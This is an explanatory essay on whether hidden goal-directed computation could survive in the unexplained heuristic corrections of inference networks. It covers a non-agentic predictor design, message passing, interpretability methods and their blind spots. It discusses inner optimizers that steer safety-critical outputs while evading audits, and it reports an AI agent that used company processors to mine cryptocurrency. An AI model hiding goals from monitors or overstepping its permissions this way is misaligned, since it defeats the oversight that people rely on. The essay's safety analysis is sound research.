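# Could goal-directed computation hide in the unexplained heuristic patches of a network?

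## What does it mean to explain a network as a known algorithm plus patches?

An inference network is a neural network that developers train to output the probability of a statement given some evidence, such as the probability that a patient has pneumonia given a chest X-ray. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine every output, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about how the network arrives at a figure by reading them one by one. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method from the weights, and it usually succeeds only in part. Researchers may find that much of a network runs something close to a textbook inference algorithm, while the rest consists of many small special-case corrections that nobody can describe as an algorithm. This partial explanation doesn't establish that the network merely calculates probabilities and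 has no goals of its own, because the unexplained corrections might contain goal-directed computation.

### A predictor built to have no goals

*Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, the nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when engineers wrap a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is finished, and anyone can read the loop. It is implicit when the weights contain a drive that nobody put there on purpose. LawZero traces implicit agency to the two usual stages of language model training: pre-training on text by people who had goals, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for accomplishing things. One of its examples comes from Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and used company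 processors to mine cryptocurrency. That system was already an agent, so the incident is a reason to want an alternative, but it isn't evidence about networks that only predict.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest design for a capable predictor without such drives, the Scientist AI Predictor, as a list of requirements and theorems. The Predictor aims to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of a statement given a broad prior and a fixed body of data, and to have no preference about what happens after it answers. A first step, contextualization, rewrites most source text as a record that somebody said something, and keeps plain factual wording for measurements, proofs, executed computations and hypotheses. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and outputs a number, Q(y | x). A second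 learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that may bear on the query. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these as well, and the system can average over them. Ordinary auditable code, called the scaffold, surrounds both components and includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. Training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward or select any predictor for what happens after its predictions are released.

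Keeping agency out of the Predictor would make it useful as a check on systems that have agency. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a supervisory model that forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed actions, within a larger system of independent verification and operational controls. A hidden goal in the Predictor would be especially damaging because other parts of that system rely on its estimates of harm.

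Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. They report no trained Predictor that anyone could analyze, and they don't prescribe how the weights should carry out the inference. If training succeeds, though, the weights must somehow approximate Bayesian reasoning over a great many connected statements, and the best-understood way to do that is message passing.

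### Message passing with two variables

Message passing, also called belief propagation, computes probabilities by sending local summaries between connected variables. The messages travel on a factor graph, a diagram of the variables and the local functions, or factors, that connect them. Working locally saves computation because a complete table of joint probabilities grows quickly with the number of variables. Weinman notes in *Inference in Bayesian Networks with Belief Propagation* that the table has 32 entries for five yes-or-no variables and more than 4,000 for a dozen.

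Two variables are enough to show the mechanism. Let A be the statement that a pump's bearing is worn, and B the statement that the pump vibrates. Suppose P(A) = 0.5, P(B | A) = 0.8 and P(B | not A) = 0.3. One factor is attached only to A and holds the prior (0.5, 0.5). A second factor connects A and B and holds the conditional probabilities. A technician then observes that the pump vibrates.

1. The factor between the variables sends A the message (0.8, 0.3), which is the probability of the observation if A is true, followed by its probability if A is false.
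2. Multiplying the message by the prior, entry by entry, gives (0.4, 0.15).
3. Dividing by the sum, 0.55, turns these into probabilities. A now has probability 0.4/0.55, or equivalently 0.8/1.1, which is about 0.73.

The message depends only on the link between A and B, so with a prior of 0.1 it would have been the same, and the probability of a worn bearing would have been 0.08/0.35, or about 0.23. With the original prior, if the pump had run smoothly, the message would have been (0.2, 0.7) and the probability would have dropped to about 0.22. We multiply in further evidence the same way. Suppose a high temperature reading has probability 0.6 with a worn bearing and 0.2 without, independently of the vibration given the state of the bearing. Multiplying in its message, (0.6, 0.2), changes the comparison to 0.24 against 0.03 and raises the probability of a worn bearing to 0.89.

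On a graph without loops, one sweep of messages inwards and one outwards gives the exact probability of every variable. On a graph with loops, the procedure can count the same evidence more than once, so it gives only an approximation and sometimes fails to converge.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is convenient because neural networks do a lot of addition. The log-odds of a statement are the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of its negation. For the pump, the even prior contributes 0 and the message contributes ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, as before.

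### Recovering an algorithm from weights

Trained networks sometimes learn this algorithm or something very close to it. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of 16 symbols from a four-level branching process in which each symbol produces two new ones with fixed probabilities. They hid one symbol and trained a four-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to predict it. Because the process forms a tree, message passing gives the exact probabilities for the hidden symbol, which they compared with the network's outputs. The two agreed closely, even though the network was trained only on the correct symbols, not the probabilities. They also agreed, though less closely, on random sequences quite unlike the training data.

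In a companion experiment, networks had to name the symbol at the root of the tree. Some were trained on data without the longer-range correlations, then tested on the full data, where message passing fitted to the reduced data is no longer optimal. Their accuracy fell to that of the mismatched algorithm. This shared shortfall is stronger evidence of a shared method than shared successes would be, which are weak evidence because any good predictor would have them.

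Garnier-Brun and colleagues also examined the network's internals. Attention maps, which record the positions each layer draws on, had blocks that matched the branches of the tree. Probes, small classifiers trained on each layer's activations, could recover a symbol's ancestors roughly as many levels up as the layer was deep. This evidence falls short of explaining the weights. Inferring a hidden symbol ordinarily takes four steps up the tree and four down, but the network had only four layers. The researchers proved by construction that four layers can suffice if the network stores more intermediate results, but they say their construction is not an exact account of what the trained networks compute. Probes in general can also detect information in a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it.

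To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene on it. They pick a behaviour and a set of inputs, then look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components, such as attention heads and neurons, and the connections between them, that suffices to produce the behaviour. Their main tool is activation replacement. An activation is the number or list of numbers that a component outputs on a given input. In a pump network like the one above, researchers run the network once on a record of a vibrating pump and once on a record of a smooth one, then copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the predicted probability of a worn bearing rises from 0.22 to 0.73, that component carries the evidence about vibration. If the probability doesn't change, the component is probably irrelevant, though another one may duplicate its work and mask the effect.

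Locating the evidence doesn't show what the network does with it. If a component carries the message (0.8, 0.3), we should be able to predict the effect of replacing it with messages that never arose in the data. For example, if we replace the activation with one that would encode (0.6, 0.2), the output should move to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, provided that the rest of the network multiplies and normalizes. A series of correct predictions like this justifies the claim that these components run the algorithm, rather than just that they matter.

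Faithfulness measures how much of the network such an account covers. It is the share of the network's behaviour that remains when researchers replace everything outside the proposed explanation by averages, usually each component's mean activation over many inputs. With m standing for some measure of the behaviour,

faithfulness = (m[explanation alone] − m[everything averaged]) / (m[whole network] − m[everything averaged]).

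Suppose that, averaged over a set of test records, vibration raises the log-odds of a worn bearing by 1.00 in the whole network. The increase is 0.93 with only the explained components left running, and zero when averages replace every component. Faithfulness is then 93 per cent. This figure depends on the choice of test records and the kind of average, and it doesn't show how the shortfall is distributed. The explanation could fall 7 per cent short on every record, or it could match the network perfectly on 93 records in 100 and miss its response entirely on the other seven.

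The core of a network is the part that researchers have explained as a known algorithm. A patch is a component that changes the output on some inputs and that nobody has described as part of any algorithm. (The literature often calls activation replacement "activation patching", which is unrelated to patches in this sense.) The boundary between core and patch partly reflects the state of research, so a patch may become part of the core once somebody works out what it does.

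For instance, a patch might be a few neurons in the pump network that add 0.4 to the log-odds of a worn bearing whenever the pump vibrates and the record carries the code of one particular factory. The output rises from 0.73 to 0.80. The correction may be sound because the sensors at that factory are unusually good, or it may come from a coincidence in the training data. An investigator who knows only when the neurons are active and how much they add can't tell which, and can't yet rule out a less innocent explanation, that the addition is related to what the factory's staff will do when they see 0.80.

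### What would count as a goal

Goal-directed computation selects outputs because of their expected outcomes. The non-agency claim is that a trained network does not choose its outputs in order to bring about outcomes.

Suppose the factory shuts a pump down whenever the estimate passes 0.75. The extra 0.4 then causes a shutdown, but it may not have been selected for that purpose. Whether it was depends on how the addition would change if the outcomes changed. If the shutdown threshold were 0.85, a computation that aimed at shutdown would have to add a little over 0.75 to the log-odds. If the factory ignored the estimates altogether, that computation would have no reason to add anything. A correction for good sensors would stay at 0.4 in both cases. Investigators might not be able to tell the two computations apart from the records they have.

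Predicting what agents do is different, even though it can involve a lot of reasoning about goals. To estimate the probability that a chess player will sacrifice a rook, a network may well have to work out what the sacrifice would achieve. It then searches for a winning line as part of its computation, but its output is still just the probability of the move, and nothing has selected that number for its effect on the game. Bengio and colleagues base their design on this distinction between honestly predicting agents, including the consequences of their actions, and being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. They also apply it to the Predictor's own outputs, so the Predictor should be able to forecast the effects of releasing an answer without choosing the answer for those effects.

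Self-fulfilling forecasts blur the distinction somewhat. Suppose that depositors react to a published forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 5 per cent, they stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is 90 per cent, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a network cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. A network that chose based on which outcome would follow would be doing goal-directed computation. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria.

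They also offer a behavioural sign of intention: reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would have only a vanishingly small chance of reaching. A network that shows this sign calls for an explanation. The absence of the sign doesn't rule out a goal, because the situation that would trigger the goal may not have come up yet.

### The argument under test

Suppose investigators analyze an inference network and identify message passing in it, but are left with patches that message passing doesn't explain. They might argue as follows.

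1. The core of the network is message passing.
2. Message passing has no goals.
3. The patches are small and idiosyncratic.
4. Therefore the network has no goals.

This kind of explanation is appealing because the arithmetic that turns (0.8, 0.3) into 0.73 doesn't depend on how anyone will use the answer, and scattered exceptions for unusual inputs don't look much like a plan.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and premise 3 is partly empirical. The evidence comes from networks that researchers have already reverse-engineered, where we can check how much of the behaviour a known algorithm explains and whether the rest resembles unrelated exceptions.

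Whether a message-passing core rules out goals, as premise 2 implies, depends on how narrowly "message passing" is defined. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves that every transformer of one type, with sigmoid functions in its feed-forward layers, performs a round of message passing per layer on some factor graph. The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so finding message passing in this broad sense cannot show whether such a network has goals. Premise 2 would need a narrower definition that specifies something about the graph and what its variables represent.

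The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A patch's small size is reassuring only if a goal-directed component would have to be larger. If inspection cannot show that a patch is harmless, calling it "idiosyncratic" may mean only that nobody has understood it yet. How worrying that is depends on whether ordinary training would put a goal into the patches.

Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish that the network is not an agent. That conclusion also requires the assumption that small, idiosyncratic parts attached to a core without goals can never, together with that core, select outputs for their outcomes. This assumption is so broad that it is hard to defend. Weaker substitutes may be enough, but the conclusion is justified only to the extent that they support it. One substitute is to bound the optimization capacity of the unexplained components, meaning how improbable an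 outcome they could reliably bring about. Another is to remove or test the patches without explaining them.

Bengio and colleagues base their safety case on what training selects, not on an inventory of the weights, and they include a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor. They remain concerned about what premise 3 would have to exclude, an inner optimizer in the Predictor's weights. This would be a search process that nobody specified, which arises in training and gives generally coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs. They concede that internal representations could encode beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. They reply that a dangerous optimizer must either show up in the explanations, where auditors can find it, or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors on the queries that matter to the guardrail, and they argue that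 such patterns are rare among predictors of similar training error. An investigator who had already identified the core might see that pattern as a few small, unexplained corrections on a narrow class of inputs and classify them as patches.

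## What do the patches look like in networks that have been taken apart?

The fullest catalogue of patches comes from arithmetic, where researchers know the right answers and the textbook methods and can check whether a network uses one of them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each push the output slightly towards the right answer, rather than a general method or a memorized table of answers. On this account, the arithmetic part of the network is nearly all patches and has hardly any core.

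### From a whole model to 200 neurons a layer

The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights. Every question consisted of two whole numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Language models handle text in units called tokens, and the researchers used only numbers that fit into one token, so that each model had to produce its answer in a single step. For each operator, they used 100 questions to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model answered correctly.

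The circuit was found by activation replacement, which copies one component's activation at a time from a run on an unrelated question, such as "21 + 17 =", into a run on "226 − 68 =" and measures how far the probabilities shift from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads mattered. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. The feed-forward layers, which are banks of neurons that process each position separately, produce the answer at that position from about layer 16 onwards. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average over the four operators.

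Nikankin and colleagues then examined single neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by the neuron's activation, so researchers can record both which inputs activate a neuron and which answers its vector makes more likely. They ranked the neurons by average effect and replaced the low-ranking ones in the later layers with averages. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, this comes to 3,200 neurons for each operator, and about 45 per cent of an operator's important neurons were specific to it.

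No single neuron calculates the answer to "226 − 68 =", which is 158. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one number alone, such as 226 being even. Their vectors often supply information to later layers and don't favour any recognizable answer.

Crude rules can combine to single out one number. In a simplified example, one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number that ends in 8, and a third for every number with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 scores 3, while near misses such as 157, 168 and 258 score only 2.

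To test this explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a particular rule. Accuracy on questions the rule applied to fell by 29 points on average, from 95 per cent, and it fell by less on other questions. We'd expect a partial fall if several rules support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from many of a question's rules at once. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These results are good evidence that the neurons matter and that the rules pick out roughly the right questions.

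The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly smaller on those questions, but this comparison leaves out whatever favoured the wrong answer.

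### Labelled and unlabelled neurons

The researchers defined the types of rule themselves after looking at many activation patterns. These included ranges, remainders after division, digit patterns and pairs of equal numbers. A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. For a rule that covered k questions, the program took the k questions on which the neuron had the strongest effect. The neuron matched the rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of those questions. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

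The test is lenient for broad rules. About half of all numbers are even, so a neuron whose activation was unrelated to parity would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50 per cent, and a modest correlation would take it past the 60 per cent threshold. Even with a narrow rule, up to two fifths of a neuron's strongest inputs can fail to fit the rule it is labelled with. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand.

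The other 9 per cent, nearly 300 neurons per operator, also affect the answers, but their activation patterns follow no clear rule. One of them, in layer 22, influences addition, and the numbers most strongly associated with it include 844, 839, 568 and 216, which have no obvious connection. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons may also be heuristics, based on abstractions that people haven't recognized. This seems plausible, and nothing in their data suggests goal-directed computation.

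However, their method couldn't have found anything harmful, because its list of rules contains only numerical patterns. If a neuron tracked even numbers and also did something unrelated on rare inputs, the program would label it a parity neuron and not record the other function. The 91 per cent therefore measures how many neurons resemble a numerical rule on arithmetic questions, not how many are harmless.

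In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Establishing a causal role requires the kind of advance prediction described for the pump network. By that standard, the arithmetic study established that the labelled neurons and the rest were all causally relevant, but it established an approximate role only for the labelled ones.

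Labels also depend on how researchers phrase the questions. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. The smallest model, for example, got 21 per cent of multiplications right in symbols and 73 per cent in code. Still, the three formats shared a compact set of important neurons. The researchers then took questions that a model answered correctly in code or words but wrongly in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

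Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states, rather than separate circuits. The repairs show that the shared neurons carry information needed for the answer. The repairs are weaker evidence of how the neurons compute the answer, because these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already partly formed, and copying their activations may amount to copying the answer.

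The labels varied much more across the formats than the neurons did. Only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, ranging from 20.1 per cent for multiplication to 53.9 per cent for addition. But between any two formats, about three quarters of all the types assigned were common to both. A label based on symbols is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to a neuron's behaviour in code.

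### Some patches may be algorithms nobody has recognized

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* doesn't settle whether these models have an algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add by rotating these positions, like the hands of a clock.

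Take 26 + 38. On the circle of period 10, 26 sits at 6, and turning by a further 8 leads to 4, the last digit of the sum. On the circle of period 100, the same procedure leads from 26 to 64. The straight line helps to distinguish 64 from 164, which lies at the same point on all four circles. In mathematical terms, the network would need an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

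which gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the final position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula based on the helix to the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance. They couldn't isolate the crucial step of combining two helices into a third, and they accept that the models may use this algorithm alongside others.

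Two of the three models also appear in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, and the findings may be compatible. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 looks like a rule about even numbers, and one that follows a slow wave looks like a rule about ranges. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives this reading some support with a small exploratory analysis, which found neurons that match the published heuristics inside circuits that each handle one digit of the result. The paper suggests that heuristic neurons may approximate digit-by-digit subroutines, but calls the results preliminary. Nikankin and colleagues hold that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism, which also includes many other kinds of rule.

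It's hard to settle the matter by comparing the papers, because the researchers tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and the model got 80.5 per cent of additions right. Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums with numbers up to 300, and it got 23 per cent right. A model might well use different methods in the two settings. But if even some of the heuristic neurons belong to a clock, then components that look unrelated when examined individually can be parts of one coordinated computation. The fact that patches look unrelated is therefore weak evidence that they don't work together.

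Networks that infer hidden states give a clearer example. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states, each of which tends to produce its own symbol. An ideal predictor would update its beliefs about the hidden state one symbol at a time. Halfway through the network, between attention and the feed-forward layer, the activations formed an intricate pattern that didn't match those ideal beliefs.

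The pattern turned out to have a simple explanation. Attention handles all earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't update step by step. It starts from the prior probability and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

prior + Σ (probability given that symbol alone − prior).

Adding the corrections from separate signs can overshoot the exact probability, as the pump from the previous section shows. Vibration alone raises the probability of a worn bearing from an even prior of 0.5 to 0.73, a correction of 0.23. A high temperature alone raises it to 0.75, a correction of 0.25. Adding both corrections to the prior gives 0.98, but the exact answer is 0.89. One more sign of this strength would push the total above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the trained transformers, the feed-forward layer then converts the sums into a close match to the exact beliefs.

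Piotrowski and colleagues modified the equations for ideal prediction to fit the limits of attention. They derived the pattern from these modified equations, which also predicted the attention weights in detail. An investigator who knew only the exact algorithm would have seen an unexplained error in the first half of the network and an unexplained correction in the second, although the two make sense only as parts of the same method.

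### How closely inference networks match exact inference

The experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues on tree-structured data remain the closest evidence on message passing itself. They used a method called hierarchical filtering, which removes longer-range correlations from the data, and it also let them follow what a network learned during training. Early on, the network's predictions agreed best with a version of message passing that ignores most of those correlations. As training went on, they agreed with versions that included correlations over longer and longer distances. A half-trained network would therefore seem to make many irregular errors if we compared it with the full algorithm, even though a truncated algorithm would describe it well.

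The looser match on random sequences, which remained after full training, is harder to explain. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute it to how unusual these sequences are. That explains why errors are more likely there, but not which components cause them. Their construction can't show which ones do, because it isn't an exact account of the trained network.

Later studies report even closer agreement. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses tasks with a known exact answer and too many possible cases to memorize. In one, a transformer is given pairs from a secret one-to-one matching of 20 symbols and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. After 17 pairs, three possible partners are left, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of one third. In another, the network has to track five hidden states under rules that change with every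 sequence.

The researchers measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the exact calculation give to any event. Over 2,000 test sequences, it averaged 0.027 on new symbols in the matching task and 0.018 in the other task. Agarwal and colleagues say their claim about exact inference concerns the function from inputs to outputs. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* reports an experiment in which the network's mean absolute error was 0.000752 on factor graphs that were not in its training data.

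A network with average errors this small can still contain a patch. The factory-specific neurons in the pump example raised a probability from 0.73 to 0.80, an error of about 0.07 if the correction is unjustified. Suppose one record in a hundred carries the factory's code and the network is exact on all the others. The mean absolute error is then about 0.0007, below 0.000752. A goal that acted only on those records would be no easier to detect from the average than a harmless quirk.

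### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In larger models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the reconstruction is imperfect, and researchers call what it misses "dark matter".

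Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this error is partly predictable. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector (15 to 72 per cent, depending on the autoencoder) and 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the part that a linear function couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew. Leaving out either the predictable or the unpredictable part made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to the size of that part.

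Bigger dictionaries may therefore leave a floor. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B. If n is the number of dictionary entries, the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

This comes to 31 per cent for a dictionary of 16,000 entries and 22 per cent for one of a million. The fitted curve stays above 18.6 per cent however large the dictionary, though Shi and colleagues point out that this is an extrapolation for one type of method and not a proven limit.

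The published figures for dark matter, the part of a network's computation that remains unexplained, are not comparable. For a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, sparse autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in activations. In an 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence that ran from input to output passed through error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures count variance, weighted paths and prompts, so nobody can convert one into another or average them into a share of the model that we understand.

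Variance can be a misleading measure of importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the representation of a concept into a component with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance and a remainder with nearly all of it. When they swapped the small component for that of another concept, the new concept entered the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. In such a case, an autoencoder could explain over 90 per cent of the variance and still miss most of what drives the output.

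### What a percentage of explained behaviour counts

To calculate the faithfulness of 0.96 for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues measured behaviour by dividing the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. This ratio is 1 when the right answer scores highest, however narrowly, and below 1 when another answer scores higher. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore isn't the same as getting 96 per cent of the questions right.

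The choice of test questions also limits what the figure shows. The test used 100 of the 45,451 subtractions that have numbers from 0 to 300 and a result that isn't negative. If a patch acts on one question in a thousand, a random sample of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Larger samples reduce this risk, and statistical bounds can quantify the reduction, provided that the test questions resemble those the network receives in use.

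Researchers can also miss rare patches because they usually rank components by average effect before studying them. A neuron that completely changes the answer to one question in a thousand may rank below one that slightly affects every answer. It would then fall outside the top 200 in its layer, and nobody would try to label it. The 9 per cent of important neurons without a label are therefore only the unexplained neurons that matter most on typical questions, rather than all the unexplained components.

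Restricting the tests to correct answers excludes even more. Llama3-8B gets 96 per cent of subtractions right, so the restriction excludes few of its answers, but Pythia-6.9B gets only 4 per cent right, so it excludes nearly all of them. The restriction makes sense if the aim is to learn how a model subtracts. But it removes some of the cases most relevant to the non-agency claim, because a network that distorted its answers to bring about an outcome would give wrong ones.

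Searching for failures can give very different results from averaging. Shi and colleagues report on a method that splits the weights of a small language model into 38,912 pieces and, for each input, marks the pieces that don't matter. The developers trained it so that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should leave the output nearly unchanged. They then used 320 steps of optimization to search for harmful combinations and found some whose removal changed the output drastically.

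## Does a message-passing core rule out goals?

Besides its claims about the patches, the argument for non-agency assumes that message passing has no goals. But message passing is a standard way to plan, so investigators can't rule out goals just by identifying it as a network's algorithm.

### A description that fits any weights

To prove that every sigmoid transformer performs message passing, *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* builds a factor graph out of the network itself. Each position in the input becomes a variable, and a number stored at that position serves as the current belief about it. The attention weights become the edges. The feed-forward layer becomes a factor that combines two incoming beliefs, m₀ and m₁:

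new belief = σ(w₀ × logit(m₀) + w₁ × logit(m₁) + b),

where logit(m) is the log-odds of m, the sigmoid σ converts log-odds back into a probability, and w₀, w₁ and b come from the network's weights.

With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this is the exact rule for combining independent evidence, starting from an even prior. For a pump that vibrates and runs hot, it adds log-odds of 0.98 and 1.10 and gives a worn bearing a probability of 0.89, as before. If b were −5, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.05. That network would hide a serious fault, but it would still satisfy the theorem, on a graph whose factor includes a strong bias against worn bearings.

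The paper calls its proof definitional, because the graph is defined as whatever makes the two computations coincide. It answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation, yet attention gathers neighbouring beliefs and the sigmoid layer combines their log-odds. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as a result about architecture, but the theorem isn't evidence about goals. Every such network would produce the same finding, so the finding has probability 1 whether or not the network has a goal, and it leaves any prior unchanged.

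Another theorem in the same paper makes it likely that some networks of this type can plan. For any Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, there are weights with which a transformer run in a loop simulates it step by step. The construction uses threshold gates, which a steep sigmoid approximates closely. Since a Turing machine can run a planning program, some weights should make a transformer plan, and "message passing" would describe those weights too.

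*Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) reaches a similar description without sigmoids, but it needs several approximations. Fu derives attention from max-product belief propagation, a variant that searches for the most probable values of the variables instead of computing their probabilities. Fu assumes that products of two-variable factors can replace any larger factor, and that the graph can change with every input. Fu then approximates the logarithm of each message by a quadratic curve around its peak, with the same curvature in every direction. Under these assumptions, the best estimate for a variable is a weighted average of the peaks of the individual messages, and attention also computes a weighted average. To match the two, Fu equates the attention weights with the strengths of the connections.

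Any attention weights can fill this role, so Fu's result is as general as the sigmoid theorem, but less exact. The evidence from trained models is also weak. Fu grouped the final-layer representations of words in four language models by similarity. Compound words such as "like-minded" joined early, and the special token that some models use to classify a whole text joined last, which Fu takes as a sign that it represents the root of the graph. But we would expect related words to have similar representations in any good language model. Fu leaves the more informative test, comparing attention with a known dependency graph, to future work.

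### The same arithmetic for diagnosis and planning

Planning as inference means choosing actions by computing which ones are probable given success. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. The planner computes the probability of each action given that the goal is reached within a set number of steps. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes this as assuming that one's actions will bring a reward, then working backwards to the actions that make the assumption most plausible.

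The pump's numbers show how it works. Let A be the statement that a robot takes the left door, and B the statement that it reaches its charger. The robot has no initial preference between left and right, so P(A) = 0.5. It reaches the charger with probability 0.8 through the left door and 0.3 through the right. Its planner sets B to true before the robot has moved. The calculation is then the same as for the pump, and gives the left door a probability of 0.73.

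| | Diagnosis | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bearing is worn | The robot takes the left door |
| B | The pump vibrates | The robot reaches its charger |
| Why B counts as true | A technician observed it | The planner assumes it |
| Message to A | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Use of the result | Someone reads it | The robot acts on it |

A robot that picks the left door with probability 0.73 reaches its charger 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if it picks at random. It can do better by repeating the calculation with 0.73 as the new prior, which gives 0.88, and repeating it again gives 0.95. Botvinick and Toussaint describe the same kind of cycle, in which repeated inference converges on the policy with the highest reward. Here that policy is to always take the left door, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

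Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the version for many steps. Each time step has a yes-or-no "optimality" variable, which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for the robot's state and action at that step. (The rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability.) Rewards of −0.22 and −1.20, for example, give 0.8 and 0.3. The planner sets all the optimality variables to true and passes messages backwards from the last step. The message for state s and action a is

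β(s, a) = P(all remaining steps are optimal | s, a),

and if all actions start out equally probable, the planner chooses each one with probability proportional to its message. The logarithms of these messages are "soft" versions of value functions, the estimates of future reward that reinforcement learning uses to choose actions. An investigator who found the pair (0.8, 0.3) in a network could therefore be looking at the reliability of a vibration sensor or at the value of two doors.

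Some programs plan this way. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes one that looks ahead a fixed number of steps, picks the earliest positive reward that seems feasible, sets that reward's variable to 1 and traces back the actions that lead to it. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) built agents that plan by passing messages on a factor graph. These outperformed agents using an established control method in two grid worlds, one with random outcomes and one where agents could see only part of their surroundings.

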